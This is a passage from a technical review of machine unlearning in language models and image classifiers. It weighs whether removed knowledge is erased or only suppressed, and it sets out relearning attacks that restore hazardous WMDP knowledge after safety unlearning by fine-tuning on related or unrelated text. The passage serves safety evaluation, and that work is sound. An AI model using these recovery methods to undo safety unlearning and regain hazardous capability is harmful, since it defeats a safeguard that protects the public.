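These measurements depend on how certain the model is, as well as on what its neurons do. When a model chooses by softmax, the sensitivity of an answer's probability P to its score is P(1 − P), which is 0.06 at 94% and 0.22 at 33%. A model that has become less certain can therefore show larger positive and negative influences even if its neurons do exactly what they did before. That would make the negative influences look stronger and hide any decline in the positive ones. Yang and colleagues did see the positive influences increase in places, which surprised them.

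Better support comes from an intervention by Yang and colleagues, who added a penalty to gradient difference that discourages negative influences from changing during unlearning. Their method, SSIUU, reduced positive influences across many more layers. After relearning on a tenth of the forget set, Llama answered 15% of the remaining questions, compared with 48% without the penalty. Preventing the growth in suppression thus made the forgetting much more durable, which would be unexpected if that growth were only an artefact of the measure.

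They also read the internal states with the logit lens, which converts the state at a middle layer into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. Between layers 18 and 27, the model unlearned by gradient difference ranked the right answer above a random wrong one only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As with "1948" at a score of −3, a result this consistently wrong shows that the model still distinguishes the right answer from wrong ones.

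### Transplanting internal states

A state that looks empty through the logit lens may still hold information in an unfamiliar form. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) therefore used a three-step test to check whether the original model can still use that state. They ran it on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, with three versions of a model: the original, the unlearned one, and one retrained without the forget set.

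1. They run the original model on a question and its correct answer, and record the probability of the answer.
2. They replace the original's internal state at one layer with the retrained model's state and record how far the log-probability drops. A large drop means that the original holds knowledge at that layer which the retrained model lacks.
3. They repeat the transplant with the unlearned model's state. If the knowledge is gone, the drop should be just as large. If it is intact, the original can finish the job and there is hardly any drop.

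For each layer,

share erased = drop with unlearned state / drop with retrained state

limited to between 0 and 1. The depth score is the average over layers, with more weight on those where the retrained model's drop is larger. Models that had never seen 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, so the scale behaves sensibly. Those figures are for a model with one billion weights, and the results were similar at three and eight billion.

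Lee and colleagues then used eight unlearning methods to produce 150 versions of the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2. The table gives the score of each method's best overall version. Lee and colleagues found that a cutoff score of 0.77 best separated models that had trained on the forget set from models that had not.

| Method | What it does to the old answer | Depth score |
|---|---|---:|
| IdkNLL | Trains "I don't know" as a shared competitor | 0.25 |
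| Gradient difference | Pushes it down | 0.52 |
| NPO | Pushes it down, with a brake | 0.62 |
| RMU | Scrambles the route to it | 0.67 |
| IdkDPO | Trains "I don't know" and pushes it down | 0.69 |
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | Pushes it down, with a brake | 0.74 |
| AltPO | Trains plausible wrong answers and pushes it down | 0.82 |
| UNDIAL | Trains the model on its own predictions with the old answer marked down | 0.87 |

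The lowest score fits interference theory well. Plain training on "I don't know" changes little except the model's answers. In one such model, yes-or-no questions scored 0.62, while every other type, such as names and book titles, scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but has no connection with a person's name. There were only 21 yes-or-no questions, so this difference needs to be replicated.

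AltPO is harder to explain because it comes closest to an A–C list yet scored much higher than a shared refusal. Perhaps a specific wrong answer does more damage to the old association. But the test cannot easily separate damage from competition. If the unlearned model's internal state strongly favours "1949", transplanting it into the original model will make that model answer "1949" too, and the probability of "1948" will fall whether or not the unlearned model has lost it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: the score stops at 1, so a model that has gone beyond the retrained one gets the same score as a perfectly unlearned one. A high score therefore shows that unlearning reached deep into the model, but not necessarily that it erased the answer. A low score is more conclusive, since the original model can still extract the answer from the unlearned model's state.

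The transplant is worth the trouble because the logit lens can overstate how much knowledge has been erased. In one example, the logit lens rated an IdkDPO model's knowledge of a historical fiction author as 80% erased, while the transplant put it at 21%. The same problem could affect the evidence for SSIUU, because Yang and colleagues relied partly on the logit lens to argue that their method leaves knowledge at chance. Despite its high score, UNDIAL did badly overall because an observer could easily tell that the model had trained on the forget set. Lee and colleagues tested the methods only on TOFU and call for trials on other benchmarks.

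### Changes in the late layers

Xiang and colleagues worked with larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught the models the facts in one language, and then made them unlearn the facts about two of the 200 authors, mainly by using DPO to favour "I don't know". Unlearning left the internal states of Qwen's early and middle layers nearly unchanged. The differences appeared towards the end, where the model turns those states into words.

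Another result suggests that the model draws on the same stored facts in both languages before it produces an answer. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish could answer only 11% of the questions in English. Unlearning the facts in English still cut its score in Turkish from 99% to about 44%. The English questions must have reached the same stored facts, even though the model could rarely answer in English.

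However, similarity between internal states is high even for unrelated questions, so a small difference in the early layers could matter. When Xiang and colleagues plotted the states in two dimensions, those for Chinese questions had already separated by layer 10. After unlearning, the states also did not return to where they had been before the model learned about the authors.

The strongest evidence for suppression comes from reversing it without any training. Xiang and colleagues made a copy of the model unlearn a different set of authors and measured the average shift in its internal states. They subtracted this shift from the original unlearned model while it answered questions. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. The shift came from other authors, so it could not have supplied the answers, and subtracting a random shift of the same size helped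 far less. Because Xiang and colleagues used the forgotten questions to choose how strongly to apply the shift, these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

We would expect a common shift if training the model to say "I don't know" blocks all the facts together, as a shared push hid old facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments. However, Xiang and colleagues found the same pattern with gradient ascent and NPO, which train no shared response. Methods that suppress each answer separately may therefore also make one small change that works for all of them. The forget set covered only two authors, though, and unlearning more material might require deeper changes.

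### Between the original weights and the unlearned ones

Cheng and Amiri looked at how forgetting builds up as the weights change. They mixed the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions,

mixed weights = (1 − t) × original + t × unlearned

and tested the models along the line from t = 0 to t = 1. For much of the way, the mixtures behaved almost like the original. On a benchmark of news articles and books, the ability to reproduce passages word for word declined first, and the ability to answer questions about them declined later. Cheng and Amiri describe this as suppressing first and unlearning later. They report it from the shape of the curves, and it is an order along a straight line between two sets of weights. Training may take another path, so the early part of the line need not correspond to the early part of training.

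A single gradual weakening could also make long quotations disappear well before short answers, even if suppression and forgetting did not differ. Suppose the chance of getting each word right falls from 99% to 95%. The chance of reproducing 50 words in a row then drops from 61% to 8%, while the chance of a correct three-word answer drops only from 97% to 86%.

Cheng and Amiri also interpolated between unlearned models and retrained ones. If two models work in a similar way, the models in between should perform about as well as the two endpoints. Most methods failed this test on the measures of forgetting, even when the unlearned and retrained models were equally useful for other tasks. Cheng and Amiri infer that these methods work by a different mechanism from retraining. NPO was the exception, but the NPO model in Lee and colleagues' comparison scored only 0.62 for depth, so passing the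 test doesn't guarantee that the knowledge has been removed.

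## Which kinds of later fine-tuning bring unlearned knowledge back?

Fine-tuning a model on some of the facts it has unlearned usually brings back the others, at least if it first learned them in pretraining, the initial training on general text. Less closely related data can also bring them back, including text on the same subject, similarly worded questions about something else, and sometimes ordinary web pages. Recovery tends to weaken as the fine-tuning data become less related to what the model forgot, but researchers disagree about what makes data closely related.

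### Retraining on other forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger count knowledge as removed only if the weights carry no information about the answer. Nobody can measure that directly in a large model, so they turn it into a contest. A developer makes a model unlearn a set of independent facts, then splits them at random into two groups, T and V. An attacker receives the unlearned model and the facts in T, and tries to recover those in V. The best unlearning method is the one that gives the lowest value of

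highest accuracy on V that any attack using T can reach

averaged over random splits. Researchers can't try every attack, so Deeb and Roger use one, which is fine-tuning on T.

Deeb and Roger tested the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 on three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP. They removed overlapping questions from WMDP, which left 785 of 3,260. They then applied gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers to the facts, written as plain statements, and kept only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material. Finally, they retrained each model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth, using multiple-choice questions.

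Every unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing, which gives 25% accuracy, inflates this figure a little. For example, if the original scored 60%, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score about 53%. It would have regained 28 of the 35 points between chance and the original's score, or about 80%.

Stronger unlearning did not prevent retraining from recovering the knowledge. In one series, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten years. They also recovered as much from a model trained with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, as they got by fine-tuning the original.

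The MMLU result is the most informative about the mechanism. Deeb and Roger split the MMLU questions into five groups by subject, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The groups had little content in common, but the model had unlearned all five together. Interference theory predicts that the fifth group will recover if one mechanism suppresses everything in the forget set. The result also agrees with the experiment by Xiang and colleagues in which a shift measured on some forgotten authors uncovered facts about others.

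### Facts taught shortly before unlearning

Results differed for randomly generated birthdays. No model could have seen these in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger taught them by fine-tuning before unlearning them. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining restored less than 35% of the original accuracy. A control that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% on the same questions, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, accuracy after retraining was only a few percentage points above the control's.

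Under a simple interference theory, training on wrong answers should only add competing answers, but here it seems to have nearly erased the original ones. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse.

The model in which they hid individual birthdays supports this explanation. They taught it the birthdays while holding the second half of its layers fixed, then made it unlearn them while holding the first half fixed, so unlearning could not change the weights that stored the birthdays. Unlearning cut accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. Facts learned in fine-tuning can evidently survive if unlearning cannot change the weights that store them.

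In an early version of the birthday experiment, retraining did recover the forgotten information, but a few names had accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared. It is unclear why a few duplicates mattered so much, and this was their only dataset of fine-tuned facts, so the contrast with pretraining needs replication.

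If unlearned knowledge returns more easily when it came from pretraining than when it came from fine-tuning, TOFU and similar benchmarks may overstate how durable an unlearning method would be for hazardous knowledge. These benchmarks fine-tune a model on invented facts and then remove them, whereas hazardous knowledge normally comes from pretraining.

### Text on the same subject

Fine-tuning can sometimes bring back even invented facts, and the relearning data need not come from the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on related material that did not contain the answers. In their TOFU experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model, unlearn ten invented authors. They then fine-tuned it on data that mentioned one book by each author and tested whether it could name the others. Recovery rose to 40% and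 then fell to 20% as relearning continued. A control model that had never learned the facts stayed at 0% throughout, so the relearning data had not supplied the titles. When the original unlearning was lighter, recovery exceeded 70%.

The model's answers help to explain the rise and fall. When asked for a book by one author, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After moderate relearning, it gave the correct title, *Le Petit Sultan*. After further relearning, it answered "Promise by the River Algiers", which looks like a distorted version of a title in the relearning data, *Promise by the Seine*. Psychologists would call this error an intrusion. The relearning data first helped the model recover the old answer, then began to compete with it.

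For another author, the model produced "The Whispering Heart" when the forgotten title was *The Whisper of Hearts*. Hu and colleagues counted this as a failure, but a model with no memory of the title would be unlikely to get so close. The near miss looks more like the result of a weakened association than of an intact one that the model is blocked from expressing.

A second experiment used a Llama-2 model that was trained to recite passages from a Harry Potter novel and then made to unlearn them. On a scale from 0 to 1, its continuations matched the book with a score of 0.84 before unlearning and between 0.01 and 0.23 afterwards, depending on the method. Fine-tuning on general facts about the main characters raised the score to between 0.44 and 0.78. A model that had never been trained to recite the passages scored 0.14 both before and after fine-tuning on the same facts. Three of the five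 unlearning methods had pushed the score far below 0.14, so a rise to that level would have been weak evidence that the model had recovered the passages, but every unlearned model rose well above it.

Hu and colleagues also built an example simple enough to control completely. They trained Llama-2 to memorise lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. The relearning data stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". Even so, after the longest relearning the pair returned in the following share of tests:

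| Times the pair occurred in the original lists | Pair produced after relearning |
|---:|---:|
| 7 | 100% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 0% |

Stronger original learning made recovery easier, as SAM would suggest, since weak memories can fail there even without a competitor.

The kind of relearning text also mattered. Lists ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, and lists of women's names restored it 20% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it only 9% of the time, the same as gibberish, so the cue word did little outside its usual surroundings. This is also consistent with SAM, which treats the surroundings as a cue.

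### Ordinary web pages

Fine-tuning on data much further from the forgotten material can also bring knowledge back. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) used RMU and LLMU to try to remove all biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent designed to keep the model's other predictions unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a general collection of web pages and tested them on multiple-choice biology questions.

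| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After web pages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

In a separate experiment on WMDP, scores returned to within two percentage points of the original in every case.

The scores after unlearning are below 25% because the models often failed to choose an option. When the Llama model unlearned with LLMU did answer, it was right 57% of the time. Much of its biology knowledge was therefore accessible before any relearning, and training on the web pages may mainly have made it answer again. RMU suppressed more of this knowledge, since the two RMU models were right only 34% and 39% of the time when they answered. Answering every question at random would give a score of about 25%, so answering more often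 explains only part of a rise to 60% or 70%.

Surviving knowledge explains Doshi and Cooper Stickland's result much more simply than relearning does. A model that had lost the subject would have had to relearn medicine, genetics and anatomy from a small, mixed sample of the web to end up close to its old score. They can't fully rule out relearning, because general web pages contain some biology and they didn't test a control model that had never learned the subject.

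"Unrelated" datasets can differ greatly in how much they share with the forgotten material. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on gibberish, its WMDP score rose only from 24.7% to 25.1%. Web pages share more with the forgotten material than gibberish does, because they are written in normal sentences and cover many subjects.

### Shared wording

Text about the same subject often has similar wording as well. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, the researchers separated the two. They made Llama-2 forget ten TOFU authors, then asked for each author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model had not unlearned. The measure of shared wording was

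similarity = 1 − (character changes needed to turn one text into the other / length of the longer text)

The second set scored 0.45 for similarity to the test material, and the first scored 0.23. In one comparison, fine-tuning on questions about the same authors restored none of the ten names at any stage, while fine-tuning on full-name questions about other authors restored up to eight. A model retrained without the ten authors recovered no names after fine-tuning on either set.

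The failure of the first set is surprising because its questions contained the missing names. For example, a question might be where a named author was born, whereas the test gave the birthplace and required the name. The first set therefore included the correct names, but not as responses to the cues used in the test.

The same pattern appeared with knowledge from pretraining. After Llama-2 had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, fine-tuning it on similarly worded trivia about other fictional worlds restored much more of that knowledge than fine-tuning it on passages about Harry Potter. The passages had little effect even though they contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions.

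In a small experiment with WMDP, fine-tuning on text that resembled the forgotten documents in form restored more unlearned knowledge than fine-tuning on text that resembled the test questions. This counts against the objection that similarly worded questions simply give the model practice at the test.

The researchers trace the effect to the way unlearning treats different parts of an answer. Many TOFU answers begin with some version of "The full name of the author is" and end with a name. Gradient ascent pushes down every word, but the opening recurs across answers, so it takes most of the damage. They tracked this with

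loss ratio = average loss on the repeated wording / average loss on the name

where a higher loss means that the model finds the words less likely. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Relearning with other authors' names repairs the shared opening, and the forgotten names follow. When the researchers supplied the opening words themselves, the unlearned model completed about 90% of the names without any fine-tuning.

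This is close to response-set suppression in people, and the differences between unlearning methods also fit that explanation. Models trained to refuse or to say "I don't know" regained nearly all the names within a few relearning steps, while models trained with gradient ascent or NPO resisted relearning better. In Lee and colleagues' transplant test, plain training on "I don't know" also left most of the knowledge in place.

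The researchers then reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, so the questions shared less wording that unlearning could suppress. After enough unlearning, no names returned during relearning, and supplying the opening words no longer helped, so unlearning had apparently affected the names themselves. But the relearning data kept the old wording, so the test does not show whether data matching the new wordings would have brought any names back. The model had also learned the names through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove.

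Shared wording probably explains only part of the recovery. Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on general text about the subject raised its WMDP score from 24.7% to 47.8% when the text was in English, and to 43.8% when it was in German. The German text shared the subject but little of the surface wording.

The two groups also disagree about whether meaningless text can restore unlearned knowledge. In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, relearning data restored more when its topic was closer to the unlearned material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that most of that advantage disappeared when every dataset received the same amount of training, and that for Harry Potter even placeholder Latin worked about as well as relevant text. The measure of recovery may explain some of the conflict with Hu and colleagues' gibberish result. The paper compared the wording of the model's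 answers with that of its original answers, and this kind of score can rise simply because a model that was producing nonsense returns to normal sentences. A multiple-choice score is less likely to rise for that reason.

### What similarity means for interference theory

According to interference theory, recovery should depend on how much the relearning data overlap with the forgotten cues and responses. For McGeoch and McDonald's volunteers, words overlapped if they had similar meanings, but for a network, two questions may overlap because they begin with the same eight words.

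The theory can accommodate this if the wording of a question is part of the cue, as the room is for a rat in an extinction experiment. It must also assume that associations have a direction, because a link from a name to a birthplace did not restore the link from the birthplace to the name. Under those assumptions, full-name questions about other authors overlap more with the test than questions about the right authors do.

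Similarity would be a circular explanation if data were called "similar" only after they had restored the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* avoids this by comparing the data inside the unlearned model. Full-name questions about other authors produced internal states closer to those of the test questions and pushed the weights in more similar directions. Researchers could use the same measurements to predict in advance whether new data will cause recovery. Palit and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to expect this to work, because in the network they analysed, training on one fact affects another in proportion to the overlap between the two facts' keys.

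Fine-tuning on data that resemble the forgotten material does not always bring it back, though. Such data can lift the suppression, but they also teach the model new responses to similar cues, as "Promise by the River Algiers" shows. Interference theory predicts both effects, but not which will be stronger after a given amount of training.

It is also unclear whether the fine-tuning data must overlap with the forgotten facts or only with whatever suppresses them. Deeb and Roger's MMLU experiment suggests that overlap with the suppression is enough, because the subjects had little in common. But all their questions were multiple-choice, so the shared format could also explain the result.

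### Four kinds of forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked at relearning data and damage to the model together. In their main experiments, Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, unlearned scientific abstracts and computer code, often through a long series of requests. They classified the results using two quantities:

damage = retain-set accuracy before unlearning − retain-set accuracy after unlearning

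lasting loss = forget-set accuracy before unlearning − forget-set accuracy after relearning

Forgetting is targeted if the damage is small and general if the damage is large. It is reversible if the lasting loss is close to zero. The labels in this table are approximate because there are no fixed cutoffs. Each cell gives accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning.

| Kind of forgetting | Example | Forget set | Retain set |
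|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, targeted | NPO | 78.9 → 51.0 → 82.7% | 65.5 → 52.3 → 65.5% |
| Reversible, general | Gradient ascent, moderate | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0% | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0% |
| Irreversible, general | Gradient ascent, strong | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1% | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8% |
| Seemingly irreversible, targeted | WAGLE | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5% | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5% |

In the first three rows, Xu and colleagues retrained the model on the whole forget set, so it could simply have learned the material again. In the first two rows, accuracy after retraining was higher than before unlearning. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning improves the model's internal organisation. A simpler explanation is that the extra training on the test documents left the model having learned more about them than it had before unlearning.

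Their comparison of relearning data is more informative. They took a model whose forget-set accuracy had fallen to zero and retrained it on three kinds of text, in different amounts measured relative to the size of the forget set.

| Amount of text | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
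| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set restored more accuracy than fine-tuning on unrelated text the size of the whole forget set. With enough text, though, data from outside the forget set also restored most of the lost accuracy. Similarly, training on the retain set can restore forgotten classes in image classifiers.

This ranking matches the idea that closer data work better, but it does not show how much specific knowledge survived. A competent model can predict much of an abstract or program it has never seen, and the unlearned model had lost that general ability too, so some of the recovery must come from regaining it. Xu and colleagues did not include a control model that had never learned the removed data, which would have separated this general recovery from the return of specific knowledge.

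### Can internal changes predict recovery?

Xu and colleagues could not tell from accuracy alone which models would recover, because the second and third kinds of forgetting both leave a model that hardly works. They therefore compared the models' internal states before and after unlearning with several measures. One shows whether the states still vary mainly in the same direction. Another, centred kernel alignment, is 1 if the states for different inputs keep the same relations to one another and close to 0 if those relations are lost. A third, Fisher information, estimates how strongly each weight affects the predictions.

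They summarise the movement of the states with

mean PCA distance = average over layers of the distance between the old and new average states

where the distance is measured along the two directions in which the original states varied most. After moderate gradient ascent the distance was about 12, and relearning reduced it to 1.4. After strong gradient ascent it was 133, and relearning only brought it down to 105. The first model had kept most of its internal organisation although its accuracy had collapsed. This can happen because a small change near the output alters the scores of every possible answer.

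The distance predicts recovery less well across different unlearning methods. In the comparison of relearning data, the unlearned Yi-6B model had a distance of 32 and reached 65.7% accuracy after training on unrelated text. The WAGLE model reached only 31.5%, although its distance was smaller, at 26. Xu and colleagues claim that the distance predicts recovery only when the relearning procedure stays the same, and these figures suggest that the unlearning method matters too.

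The only case that might count as targeted erasure came from WAGLE, a method that estimates which weights matter most for the forget set and concentrates the unlearning on them. Xu and colleagues found that retraining on unrelated text afterwards had little effect on Yi-6B, Qwen3-8B or Llama-3-8B. When they unlearned Yi-6B slightly more mildly and retrained it on half of the retain set, accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 46.9%. Across these tests, unlearning lowered retain-set accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points.

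But Xu and colleagues tested these models only against weak attacks. They did not retrain them on any of the forget set, although a tenth of it had been enough to restore the models in their main experiments. They also did not try text chosen to match the forgotten material in form. Deeb and Roger judge a method by its result against the best attack, so by their definition it is too early to say that WAGLE removed any knowledge.

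### How strong is the evidence for hazardous knowledge?

In these studies, only the experiments on harmless material, such as birthdays, book titles and invented names, included controls that had never learned the material. The experiments on hazardous knowledge had no such controls. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on general text that was related to WMDP but did not directly answer its test questions, then had GPT-4 rate the models' written answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr's average score was 5.9 before unlearning, between 1.1 and 2.2 after unlearning with five different methods, and between 5.0 and 6.2 after relearning.

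These ratings measure how well an answer addresses the question. Unlearned models often wrote nonsense, so some of the rise may come from their writing readable prose again. The general text may also have helped the models write plausible answers. A control model that never learned the material would show how much these two effects contribute.

Deeb and Roger account for new learning better, because they removed overlapping WMDP questions and tested facts that were not in the relearning data. But they ran their control only on the birthdays, so they relied on their own judgment that the remaining WMDP questions were independent. Their test was also multiple-choice, which raises a different problem.

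Hu and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores and ratings of written answers can show different amounts of recovery in the same model. RMU lowered a model's multiple-choice score on WMDP from 52% to 31%, and relearning raised it to 48%. The rating of its written answers fell from 5.9 to 1.9 and recovered only to 2.2, because the model mostly repeated a single word or symbol. When the researchers used their knowledge of which part of the model RMU had altered, the rating rose to 4.8, but the multiple-choice score reached only 40%.

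A good multiple-choice score can therefore show that information survived in the weights even when the model cannot yet produce it in a written answer. It is weaker evidence of how much the model could help an attacker.

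## Is forgetting more lasting when the weights themselves are worn down or replaced?

At least in image classifiers and small language models, unlearning that shrinks or scrambles a network's weights usually withstands later fine-tuning better than unlearning that changes only its answers. Fresh networks that never held the knowledge withstand it better still. However, the more lasting methods often reduce general ability, and several results contradict this pattern.

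### How to make weights decay

A model's saved weights don't change with time, so researchers who want decay have to produce it deliberately. They can shrink the weights, set some to zero (pruning), add random noise, or discard the weights and start again from random ones.

Shrinking can hide a fact without removing it, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show with a model that has a single weight. The weight starts at 0, and the fact to learn is a label, either +1 or −1. One training step on the label moves the weight to η × label, where η is the step size. Each later step on harmless data, for which the correct answer is 0, multiplies the weight by 1 − η. After n of these steps,

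weight = η(1 − η)ⁿ × label

If η is 0.1 and n is 50, the weight is about +0.0005 or −0.0005. The model's answer is practically 0 in both cases, but the weight's sign still reveals the label. The model has therefore lost no information by Deeb and Roger's definition. Adding noise much larger than 0.0005 would destroy nearly all of that information.

The surviving trace leaves this model only about a two-thousandth of the way to the right answer, so it would relearn the label barely faster than a model that had never seen it.

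### Fine-tuning on the retain set alone

Siddiqui and colleagues made the closest comparison between wearing down the weights and training new answers over old ones. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and made it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They then fine-tuned it on the retain set, which contained none of those pictures.

With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, even though the model was never shown those pictures again. A control retrained from scratch without the pictures stayed just under 50%, so excess recovery was about 50 percentage points.

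| Method | What it does | Forgotten pictures after fine-tuning on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Pushes answers away from the original model's | Nearly full recovery |
| Random relabelling | Trains wrong labels | Nearly full recovery |
| Circuit breakers | Pushes internal states away from the original model's | Nearly full recovery |
| Weight decay | Shrinks weights during fine-tuning | More resistant |
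| Sparsity | Drives weights to zero during fine-tuning | More resistant |
| Weight distortion | Adds noise to every weight, then fine-tunes | Much more resistant |
| Retraining from scratch | Starts again without the pictures | No recovery |

The contrast between interference and decay largely predicts this. Random relabelling comes closest to the A–B, A–C design, and it was among the least durable methods. But Siddiqui and colleagues drew a new random label at every step, so no single competing label had time to become established.

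In the weight-decay method, each step of fine-tuning changes a weight as follows:

w ← (1 − ηλ) × w − η × gradient on the retain set

Here λ sets the rate of decay, and the gradient is the direction in which the error on retained pictures rises fastest. Training rebuilds the weights needed for the retained pictures, while the others keep shrinking. The sparsity method instead subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every weight, which can bring small weights to zero. Both methods resemble Thorndike's law of disuse, but disuse alone was not enough, because fine-tuning on the retain set without either penalty did not make the model forget.

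Siddiqui and colleagues also tried two abrupt treatments, halving every weight and setting a random fifth of the weights to zero, each followed by fine-tuning on the retain set. They don't single out either treatment as resistant. Halving should achieve little by itself, because these classifiers normalise the output of most layers, which largely cancels the effect of scaling all the weights equally.

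The kind of picture matters as much as the method. Siddiqui and colleagues used a published score of how consistently networks classify each picture to pick out the unusual aeroplanes. Neither typical aeroplanes nor a random selection could reveal a difference between methods, because the retrained control already recognised them. No unlearning method can be expected to remove the ability to recognise such pictures for good, because a lasting method can only remove what the model had to memorise.

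A model unlearned with SCRUB also recovered somewhat less when the researchers fine-tuned it on new pictures of the same ten classes instead of the retain set, which came from the original training data. The original pictures may help restore the old weights, much as one article in a repeated sequence helped a language model recover the articles around it in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

### Does moving the weights further help?

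Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that models relearn easily when unlearning has barely moved their weights. They measured the movement with

distance = √(sum over all weights of (unlearned weight − original weight)²)

SCRUB, random relabelling and circuit breakers moved the weights only slightly, while weight decay and sparsity moved them further. In general, the models whose weights moved furthest resisted relearning best.

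A second test measured linear mode connectivity. It mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions, as Cheng and Amiri did, and looked for a barrier, meaning a mixture at which accuracy collapses. There was a barrier between the original model and the retrained one, and between the original and the models unlearned with weight decay or sparsity. There was none between the original and the SCRUB model, which suggests that SCRUB had only slightly altered the original solution.

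The researchers then designed methods to produce these properties. Weight distortion, the noise method in the table, moves the weights at random. A second method rewards the model for moving further from its original weights while it trains on the retain set. Both were much more resistant to relearning than the earlier methods. A third method creates a barrier by making the model halfway between the old and new weights perform badly. It produced the largest barrier but moved the weights relatively little. It resisted relearning less well on CIFAR-10, so distance was the better predictor of resistance, although the barrier method did well on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

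A model can move far from its old weights by enlarging them rather than letting them decay, and the method that rewards distance doesn't require any weight to shrink. Halving every weight also moves a model far but leaves its knowledge largely intact. Distance may matter mainly because it makes it harder for brief fine-tuning to undo the unlearning.

The methods that best resisted relearning also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. They were also sensitive to their settings. When Siddiqui and colleagues moved to a network with about twice as many weights and kept the same settings, the method that rewards distance became vulnerable to relearning.

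For language models, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the total distance the weights move can be a misleading measure of how lasting the forgetting is. A large change may fall mostly on weights that matter for the retain set, which damages the model without making the forgetting last, while a small change can be durable if it falls on the weights that matter most for the forget set. The paper therefore proposes measuring where the change is concentrated.

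### Blending the weights with random ones

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, apply something close to continuous decay. At every step of unlearning, they mix the current weights with a new set of random ones:

new weights = α × current weights + (1 − α) × random weights

These methods also train on the retain set, and some versions use gradient ascent on the forget set. Without that training, the share of the original weights left after t steps would be αᵗ, which is 37% after 100 steps when α is 0.99.

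Judging by the arithmetic, the mixing seems mostly to shrink the weights, although Tran and Woo describe it as a gradual return to an untrained network. The random weights differ at each step, so they largely cancel out. With α at 0.99, their combined spread settles at only about 7% of that in a fresh network.

To measure resistance, they fine-tune the model on the forget set and add up its remaining error at each step:

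relearning delay = sum over steps of (current error − lowest achievable error)

Mixing random weights into image classifiers consistently produced a long delay. In one test, where the models had to forget half of their training pictures, the model with random mixing classified 48% of the forgotten pictures correctly, compared with 43% for a retrained model and 63% for SCRUB. It was as accurate as the retrained model on new pictures, but 5 percentage points worse on the retained ones.

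The delay score can be misleading, because a model that starts with a large error gets a high score even if it improves quickly. SalUn, which concentrates on the weights most relevant to the forget set, also scored well on delay, but it classified only 56% of the retained pictures correctly in the same test. Tran and Woo also retrain the model on the forget set itself, so they measure savings rather than held-out recovery.

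In image generators, by contrast, a model that produced less nudity after unlearning was, if anything, slightly quicker to relearn it. Tran and Woo made Stable Diffusion forget how to produce nudity, using either SalUn or ESD, which steers the generator away from a concept. Adding random mixing to ESD cut the nudity score from 0.41 to 0.22, but also reduced the relearning delay from 538 to 524. Adding gradient ascent as well reduced the delay to 517. The same additions also reduced the delay with SalUn. These differences are all below 5%, and Tran and Woo suspect that they come from the optimiser used for relearning.

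### Short-term and long-term forgetting in image generators

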